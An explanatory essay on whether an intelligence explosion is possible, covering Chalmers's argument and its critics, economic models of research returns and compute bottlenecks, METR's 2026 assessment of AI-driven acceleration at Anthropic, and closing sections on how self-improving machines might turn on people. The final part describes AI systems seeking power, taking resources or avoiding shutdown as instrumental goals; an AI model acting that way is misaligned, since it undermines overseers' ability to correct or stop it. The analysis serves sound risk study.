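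A person is more general still. A person who sees a sequence that keeps repeating heads, tails, tails will spot the pattern, while Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads that approaches one third. The theorem describes the case where every possible sequence is equally likely, in which none of these methods would beat guessing. In the actual world, the future resembles the past, and some methods work across far more situations than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this difference in generality by noting that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

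His reply shows that some minds are more general than others, but "10 per cent more intelligent" also needs a scale. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that growth which is exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, though he calls this a quibble. Chalmers had already accepted the point. He asks only for a measure that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence, and many different measures could do that.

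Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. He supposes that systems with more of some ability G, such as programming, are proportionately better at creating systems that have G. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G will explode. Another ability H, such as scientific reasoning, will explode too if a high enough level of G guarantees any given level of H.

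This answers Chollet's objection but weakens the conclusion, because programming ability could explode while the abilities people hope for or fear do not. Chalmers treats how strongly programming ability is connected to these other abilities as an open question. Human abilities tend to correlate, but he warns that machine abilities may not.

### Thresholds, speed and limits

Walsh sees no reason to treat human-level intelligence as a tipping point, as many accounts of the singularity do. Human intelligence is a range on a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and he asks whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Believers in the singularity answer that people are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what they need to prove, that people are intelligent enough to design a machine that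 can start a runaway process.

Walsh is right that nobody has proved this, but the argument only needs a system that can design something better than itself, whether or not the human level is special. Chalmers notes that such a system could in principle start well below human level. Walsh accepts that there may be a tipping point somewhere, and in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He disputes the runaway growth that would come next, so he and Chalmers disagree mainly about the third premise.

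Walsh also argues that speed is no substitute for intelligence. Computers work faster than brains, but a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to inferring a singularity from faster chips. Chalmers avoids it by treating intelligence and speed as independent, so he doesn't count a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that a machine may have better ways of representing a problem, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as its speed.

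How fast the machines think would still affect how long the process takes. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, but ran their experiments on ordinary computers, might make progress about 50 times as fast.

Walsh's last two arguments concern limits. No machine can send a signal faster than light, and no amount of computing power will solve a problem that mathematicians have proved undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case of it correctly. These limits rule out infinite intelligence but, as Walsh accepts, don't establish how far above human intelligence the maximum is. Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently come close to that maximum. Roman Yampolskiy, who replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), had earlier made similar arguments about limits but considered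 a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

### One machine against a civilisation

Chollet also objected that no single person could build an AI system from nothing, because it depends on knowledge that billions of people, with their books, computers and mathematics, built up over centuries. He concluded that one superhuman AI could no more design its own superior than one human could. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve most of its great problems.

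In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues that differences between people reveal little about what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that humans can't. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about Go, without studying any human games. He also recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online.

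These examples refute the general claim that no single system can outdo the accumulated work of many people, but they are less helpful for judging AI design. The rules of Go never change and a computer can determine the winner, so AlphaGo Zero could practise millions of times entirely on its own hardware. An AI designer has to train each new system and test how well it works.

Chollet's objection also applies only to a single, highly intelligent AI working in isolation. A capable AI system could run as thousands of copies that do research together, with their own tools and records. Whether they would speed up AI research depends on the bottlenecks they ran into.

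### Skill at a task and skill at improving

Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but that this had not improved deep learning itself. People had to design every better algorithm. People are not good at improving their own minds either. Learning a particular skill is easier than learning how to learn, and scores on IQ tests have risen only slowly over a century.

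Good's definition rules out this gap because his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of learning algorithms. But this also makes the definition harder to satisfy. A system that beats everyone at mathematics and medicine but is a mediocre AI researcher is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, so his argument does not apply to it. Similarly, Chalmers can choose design ability as the ability G that grows in his version, but he then needs evidence that people can build machines with more of it than people have.

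Since Walsh wrote, AI systems have begun to improve parts of their own software and training. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a sceptic, gives two examples in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its coding agent's software and tests each change on programming benchmarks, and some changes make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that engineers use to train the language model it runs on.

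So Walsh's claim that deep learning does not improve itself is no longer quite true, though people still choose the objectives and design the tests. These systems show that a machine can be good at a task and also help improve the tools behind it, but they don't show that the two abilities rise in proportion, which Chalmers's argument requires.

### New concepts and the synthesis of life

Klainerman accepts that machines will get better at tasks people have defined, but doubts whether they can come up with new concepts. People supply the objective when a model is trained, and he asks what objective could have led to the discovery of calculus, genetics or quantum mechanics. He also asks what series of small improvements leads from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects AI research to keep depending on people for its major new ideas for the foreseeable future.

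He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have pursued for about seventy years. They have made some of the pieces. In 2010, for instance, a laboratory-made genome took control of an existing bacterial cell. But nobody has assembled a living cell from non-living parts, and reactions that work on their own can fail when other chemicals are present. John Sutherland, a leading and optimistic researcher, wrote in 2017 that the field was "not yet close" to getting from simple chemicals to a living system.

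Klainerman thinks AI is in a similar position. Engineers can improve each component, but no one has shown that the components could keep improving one another without people. He allows the AI system to use outside computing power, electricity and data, so in the terms used for self-copying factories, he requires only closure of information.

The comparison is a useful warning that working parts may not add up to a self-sustaining whole, but it is a weaker reason to think that self-sustaining improvement can't happen. Life did begin somehow, so the failure of laboratories to repeat it doesn't show that it is impossible. Also, a cell dies if one essential process is missing, while an AI company can have people do whatever its machines can't and hand tasks over to the machines one at a time.

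Chalmers's argument from evolution also suggests an answer to the question about objectives. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced brains that discovered calculus, so a crude objective can lead to a mind that forms new concepts. But evolution took an enormously long time, and Chalmers allows that it may also have needed great luck or an unrepeatable history.

### The mathematical results of 2026

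Klainerman wrote his essay while mathematicians were reacting to a run of results from AI systems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. An internal OpenAI system produced a proof that such a flow can break down. Klainerman says the effort reportedly used up to 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars of computing.

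On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a person who proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, "no questions asked".

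Some of this work still needs checking. OpenAI published a version of the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared it with the written paper and found that the two do not match. For example, the Lean code proves a weaker version of one estimate in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The company also announced in late October that a model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof.

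An academic who worked with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denies this.

Even with these reservations, the results count heavily against the view that AI can only repeat what is in its training data. Klainerman does not hold that view. He accepts that many of the proofs are correct and expects machines to prove more and more theorems, but he argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory changed the whole of algebra. Klainerman says mathematicians have all but forgotten Abel's proof.

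By that standard, the 2026 results look more like Abel's work than Galois's. People had posed the problems using existing concepts, and a proof is either correct or not. Klainerman also thinks the Navier–Stokes solution reveals little about real fluids. It relies on a specially designed outside force, which the prize rules allow.

But the results don't show that AI can't form new concepts. A model given 4,000 ready-made problems doesn't need to invent a new field to solve them. Mathematicians complain that many of the papers are almost impossible to follow, so any new ideas in the proofs may take years to find. One earlier result may already be more fruitful. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof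 has already inspired further work, though the company has an interest in saying so.

A clearer test would be whether mathematicians adopt definitions and questions that come from machines. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would produce such definitions and questions within a few years. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. The results so far aren't enough to tell which of them is right.

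An intelligence explosion might not need conceptual advances like Galois's. Walsh observed in 2016 that deep learning had improved largely through bigger networks and more data, which takes engineering more than new concepts. If much further progress comes the same way, machines could advance AI a long way before they needed a new framework. Klainerman's objection would then limit how far an explosion could go, but wouldn't prevent it from starting. The mathematical results are only indirect evidence about machines' ability to design AI, because a computer can check a proof in Lean, but there is no comparable way to check whether a new AI design will work.

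### What logic settles and what needs measuring

Chalmers's argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts its three premises has to accept the conclusion. The objections that seem to prove an intelligence explosion impossible do not prove it. The no-free-lunch theorem is about a world without patterns, and the limits set by physics and computation may lie far above human intelligence. The argument also does not require human-level intelligence to be a special threshold.

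Logic alone cannot show that the premises are true. The first is a forecast about what engineers will be able to build. The second has some support from experience, since people have kept finding ways to improve machine learning. Estimates that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for training since 2019 also support it. But neither premise establishes how capable machines could become once they took over the design work.

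That depends on proportionality, which researchers would have to test because defining terms can't settle it. They would need a measure of design ability that means something in practice, such as how long a system takes to find an improvement of a given size. They would then track it over several generations of AI and check whether other abilities rise with it. One generation is not enough because, in the example with scores, the sequence that explodes and the one that stalls below 122 both begin with a machine that scores 110.

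## Whether the gains would compound or fade

Chalmers's argument depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in design ability, but nobody has a scale for measuring either. Economists therefore ask a similar question about the efficiency of AI software, which they can at least estimate. Software is twice as efficient when the same chips can do twice as much work with it, such as running twice as many copies of an AI researcher. The gains compound if the extra copies achieve the next doubling in less time than the last one took, and fade if it takes them longer.

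### The returns to research

The simplest model has two rules. Let A be the efficiency of the software and E the total research effort put into it so far.

- A grows in proportion to E raised to the power r, so each doubling of total effort brings r doublings of efficiency.
- AI systems do all the research, and the effort they supply each month is proportional to A.

The number r measures the returns to research. To double A, researchers have to multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r). The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort, but the AI systems now supply effort twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

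If the first doubling takes six months, the total time comes to:

| Doublings of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 13 months | 18 months | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 17 months | 2.5 years | 15.5 years |
| 10 | 20 months | 5 years | More than 500 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. Any number of doublings would fit within 20.5 months, so something outside the model has to stop the process. With r = 1, efficiency doubles every six months for as long as the model applies. With r = 0.5, the first three doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months, and efficiency rises by the same fixed amount every six months. AI systems do all the research in every column, so complete automation does not guarantee an explosion.

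Values of r close to 1 are hard to tell apart with only a rough measure of efficiency and two or three doublings to study. If r is 1.2, the first three doublings take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, and the process runs away in under five years. If r is 0.8, they take 6, 7.1 and 8.5 months, and progress keeps slowing down.

The model also sets no lower limit on how long a doubling can take. With r = 2, the tenth doubling takes about eight days, less time than companies need to train a large model today. Ord argues that economic models have made this kind of runaway growth look easier to reach than it is, because they leave out the time each generation takes.

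### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the gains would fade, partly because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. He cites computer chips, where the number of transistors doubled about every two years for decades. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

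The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same forty years or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which makes r roughly 5 in the model. The true figure is probably lower, since engineers also had better tools and much more expensive factories. Even so, ideas can become far harder to find without r falling below 1. Chip research didn't run away, because better chips didn't produce more chip researchers, though with AI they might.

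Thorstad also argues that more transistors do not bring proportionately more intelligence. For instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. This objection partly depends on the choice of scale, as Walsh's point about logarithms did. A fixed rise in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale measures how much better a system has become at research.

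AI software may have a different r from chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) use a model in which r, the returns to research, equals λ/(1 − φ). Here φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the next improvement. When φ is below 1, improvements of a given percentage get harder to find as the software gets better. The other term, λ (lambda), describes how much effort researchers waste when many work at once.

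The second number, λ, matters a lot for AI because an AI company would get much of its extra labour by running copies in parallel. If φ is 0.5 and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, λ is 1 and r is 2, as in the explosive column of the table. If they make progress only 1.4 times as fast because they duplicate each other's work, λ is 0.5 and r is 1. Growth is then steady and exponential rather than explosive, even though ideas are no harder to find.

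For the size of r, Whitfill and Wu rely on Erdil and colleagues (2024), who found that r may be above 1. But the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields, so nobody can yet confidently place AI software in one column of the table.

The model can also explain why fast progress in the past doesn't prove that AI can sustain it alone. With a fixed number of human researchers, successive doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months even when r = 1. AI companies have offset this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up. On this view, AI could do more and more of the research without progress visibly accelerating.

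### The computing bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI most tests run on chips. Better software can quickly multiply the number of AI researchers, while new chip plants and power stations take years to build. The simple model ignores this difference. Whitfill and Wu add computing power for experiments as a second input, hold it fixed, and ask what happens when only research labour grows.

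Whether the gains compound or fade depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips with more thought, for example by designing better small experiments. When σ is below 1, they need both inputs, and adding more of only one soon stops helping. When σ is zero, adding researchers without adding computing power for their experiments contributes nothing.

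The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula with both inputs weighted equally. It gives the growth in useful research effort when labour grows and computing power stays the same:

| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 10,000-fold | Just under 2-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |

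With σ at 0.5 and computing power given a weight of one half, research effort can never double, even with unlimited AI researchers. If that weight were one tenth, research effort could rise almost tenfold, but no further.

Once effort reaches the cap, even a high r can't produce an explosion, because each doubling still needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, while effort is added at a constant rate. If r = 2 and the first doubling at the cap takes six months, the next two would take about 8.5 and 12 months. Growth at the cap could speed up only if φ were above 1, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

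More efficient software can get more experiments out of the same chips, but whether that solves the problem depends on how large the experiments need to be. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so companies may need experiments close to the size of their largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better software doesn't increase the number of such experiments, because it makes the experiments and the largest models more powerful in the same proportion.

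### Estimates from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests the two inputs can replace each other.

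Two versions of the calculation gave opposite results. Counting raw computing power gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. Counting experiments near the size of the largest models gave −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, more researchers are useless without more experiments. The results differ because the largest models kept growing, so a near-full-size test became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper.

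The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' spending on research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it guarantees that the number of full-size experiments stays constant. Their staff numbers include everyone from researchers to salespeople.

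Whether the gains would compound therefore depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems would be no better than people at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on small ones. If AI systems became much better at this, the same chips would support more useful research. Data from 2014 to 2024 can't show whether they will, since people did nearly all the research in those years.

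### Work that only people can do

Whitfill and Wu's model starts with an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the period before such a system exists and leaves aside the computing bottleneck. In its model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and people still have to do some of them. Better AI gets more work out of each chip on the tasks AI can already do, and it shrinks the share of tasks that need people.

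Suppose people have to do one tenth of the work of research and AI systems do the rest. Even if all the researchers move to the human tenth, research can become at most ten times as fast. Making the AI systems a thousand times cheaper can't raise that limit, but reducing the human share to one twentieth doubles it, as in Binder's calculation for factories. A company could therefore report huge gains in efficiency while a few decisions that only people could make still limited its research.

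Cunningham and colleagues combine such effects by treating AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each loop has several links, such as from better AI to more research work, and from more research work to better algorithms. A link's elasticity is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its overall strength.

Suppose a loop has two links, with elasticities of 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.2, so an initial improvement of 10 per cent produces a further 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 12.5 per cent. AI has improved itself, but the loop has added only a quarter to a gain that came from elsewhere. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last, and the loop could keep speeding up without more people or chips.

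A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. Naam reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. In the simple example, where 1 is the break-even point, its current strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2.

These two judgements are not independent, because Naam's chart of the loop uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. The loop's strength can also change as AI systems take over more tasks, so it is hard to predict from a weak loop today when, or whether, its strength will reach 1. Naam himself says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

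### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some of the missing data exist inside AI companies. The most detailed outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it.

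METR's work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

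Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the gaps, which include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. This is the information an economist would most want for estimating r or σ.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

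### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that Anthropic's scores have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

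The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. A combined index also needs an assumption about how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones, which affects how large a gain near the top of the scale appears. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

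The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR included models from all developers, it found growth at only 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic comes from more accurate scores rather than faster progress.

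Recent unreleased models, by contrast, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks that with only the public models, a reader could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Brinsa also reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

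METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic's public estimate had been slightly lower. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe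 from those models was low.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Companies usually get better models by using more computing power in training, but METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80 per cent. If that guess and the 1.9 figure are both right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without help from AI.

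Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much credit AI deserved. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

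The interviews suggest how AI could be speeding up the work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. With AI assistance, they try many more of their ideas. In this account, AI reduces the setup time, but people still come up with the ideas and decide which are worth testing.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. For now, the speed-up comes mostly from people working with AI, which is far from the simple model's loop of AI systems doing all the research.

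Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's figure for progress. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead estimated productivity from the amount of code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

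If researchers really do 12 times as much work while models improve only twice as fast, scarce computing power could be absorbing most of the gain. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, 12 times as much labour gives only 1.8 times as much research effort, which is close to the twofold improvement. But this match is weak evidence of a bottleneck, because people may greatly overestimate their own speed-up. If the true gain in output is closer to twofold, as Kwa's lower bound allows, there is no gap for a bottleneck to explain.

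METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would block further progress in the next 12 months. Thezvi takes this as a reason to expect full recursive self-improvement perhaps within a year. METR was more cautious. It said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its current one. Anthropic removed the details, so nobody outside can judge which reading they support.

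### A faster rate and a rising rate

If the time it takes capability to double falls once, from 12 months to six, growth is faster but still exponential, as in the r = 1 column. In an explosion, the doubling time would keep shrinking. METR compared one period with another, so its main estimate can show that the rate of progress rose after October 2025, but not whether it will keep rising.

Anthropic's outside inputs also kept growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but ordinary growth in computing power could still have supported it. The acceleration may therefore not be self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. A company could improve its models twice as fast with help from AI and still slow down if it stopped adding chips and people.

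METR's findings weaken part of Naam's case but do not refute it. In September, before METR published the scores of models that Anthropic had never released, Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. If METR is right, there was an acceleration that outsiders could not see, and AI probably caused most of it. But Naam's main claim is that the loop is too weak to keep going by itself, and METR's public figures do not measure the loop's strength or show how it changes as models improve.

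Progress at twice the old rate is more than many specialists expected, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the gains would compound. Thezvi says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If AI systems soon start contributing to training without close supervision, less of the work would need people, which would raise the limit on speed. METR therefore sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

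Another year of measurements would help distinguish the possibilities. If the rate stays near twice its old level while AI systems take on much more of the research, a bottleneck or harder problems are limiting what the extra labour adds. If the rate rises again without a matching rise in chips and staff, that would be much stronger evidence of compounding. The measurements would need to include published scores for internal models, because public releases can lag behind those models by months.

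### Progress where a computer can check the answer

METR's estimate covers only tasks with clearly stated criteria for success. Salvaggio argues that this limit exists because AI progress is fast only where results can be checked automatically. If he is right, AI systems could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at the parts of research that need judgement, and those parts could hold back the rest.

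An automatic check helps both during and after training. During training, a computer can mark millions of attempts, far more than people could read. After training, an agent can try a problem a thousand times and keep an attempt that passes. Suppose an agent succeeds on average once in a hundred tries. A hundred tries give it about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a reliable check identifies which try succeeded. Without a check, someone has to search for the success among 99 failures that may look just as convincing.

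Benchmarks also need a scoring rule, so they mostly measure progress where it is easiest. The growth rate of an index made from benchmarks can therefore double even if the growth rate of other abilities does not. METR accepts that the link between its measure and wider ability is uncertain. The problem grows as models approach the top of the scale. Bot Mutiny reports that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the tasks.

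Much AI research can be checked automatically, so Salvaggio's argument is a weaker reason to expect an early halt. A computer can measure how fast a program runs or how well a newly trained model predicts text. AlphaEvolve relies on such checks, and Whitfill and Wu report that algorithms it discovered reduced the time to train a language model by 1 per cent. That saving is small, but many like it could add up, and an agent can look for them day and night.

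The most important checks in AI research are slow and expensive. A computer needs very little computing power to verify a long proof written in Lean. But to find out whether a new training method works in a large model, a company may have to train one, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A check can therefore be fully automatic and still limit the pace of research. More AI researchers would produce more proposals to test, but they would have to share the same chips.

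Other questions have no ready-made check. An automatic test can show whether a method raised a benchmark score, but not whether the benchmark measures anything useful or which line of research will matter in two years. People answer such questions through experience and argument, and they are often wrong. AI systems may learn to answer them by practising on checkable tasks, as students prepare for open problems by doing exercises with known answers. How far the skills carry over has to be tested, and scores on well-specified tasks don't measure it.

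## Why self-improving machines might turn on people, and why they might not

Faster AI research would not by itself hurt anyone. For the fear of a runaway singularity to come true, people would also have to lose control of the machines and then come to harm. The worry that machines will "turn on" their makers can mean at least four different things, and the weakest case is for rebellion, the version usually shown in films.

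### Four meanings of "turn on"

A machine revolts when it attacks people from a motive of its own, such as resentment or a wish to rule. Self-improvement does not obviously supply such a motive, since getting better at designing machines gives a system no reason to resent anyone. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions that language models learn from text that includes a lot of science fiction, so a model might copy the rebellious machines in the stories. It would then act out a revolt without resentment, and it would not have to improve itself first.

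Literal harm is harm that a machine causes as a by-product of pursuing a goal exactly as people gave it. Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* gives a harmless example from 2011. Two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising the price of a book about flies in response to each other, until it reached $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. Programs this simple can cause literal harm, so it does not depend on self-improvement either.

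A machine seeks power when it takes resources or avoids shutdown because doing so helps it reach some other goal. To do this, it must be able to plan several steps ahead, but it doesn't have to improve itself. It would have to be extremely capable to threaten a whole society, though, and self-improvement is one way it might become so.

Misuse means that hostile people direct a machine against others. The machine does what its user intends, so it need not malfunction. Self-improvement would matter only by giving those people stronger tools.

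### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Two American scientists argued about most of this in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Many people had inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so had dismissed Butler's predictions.

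His counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It judged positions by factors its programmer had chosen, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing, went through its past games, and changed the weight of each factor to match the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who sees a wall only when the car is about to hit it will crash even if the brakes work. Similarly, an off switch helps only if people know in time that they should use it. Wiener imagined a computer running a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months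 earlier.

Wiener also worried about what people would ask machines for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener expected a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games to follow its instructions just as literally. If the rules of the game did not match what the country using it really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy that country. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

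Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whom the checkers program had beaten, published a refutation that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in its central passage, which is quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he said, was to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

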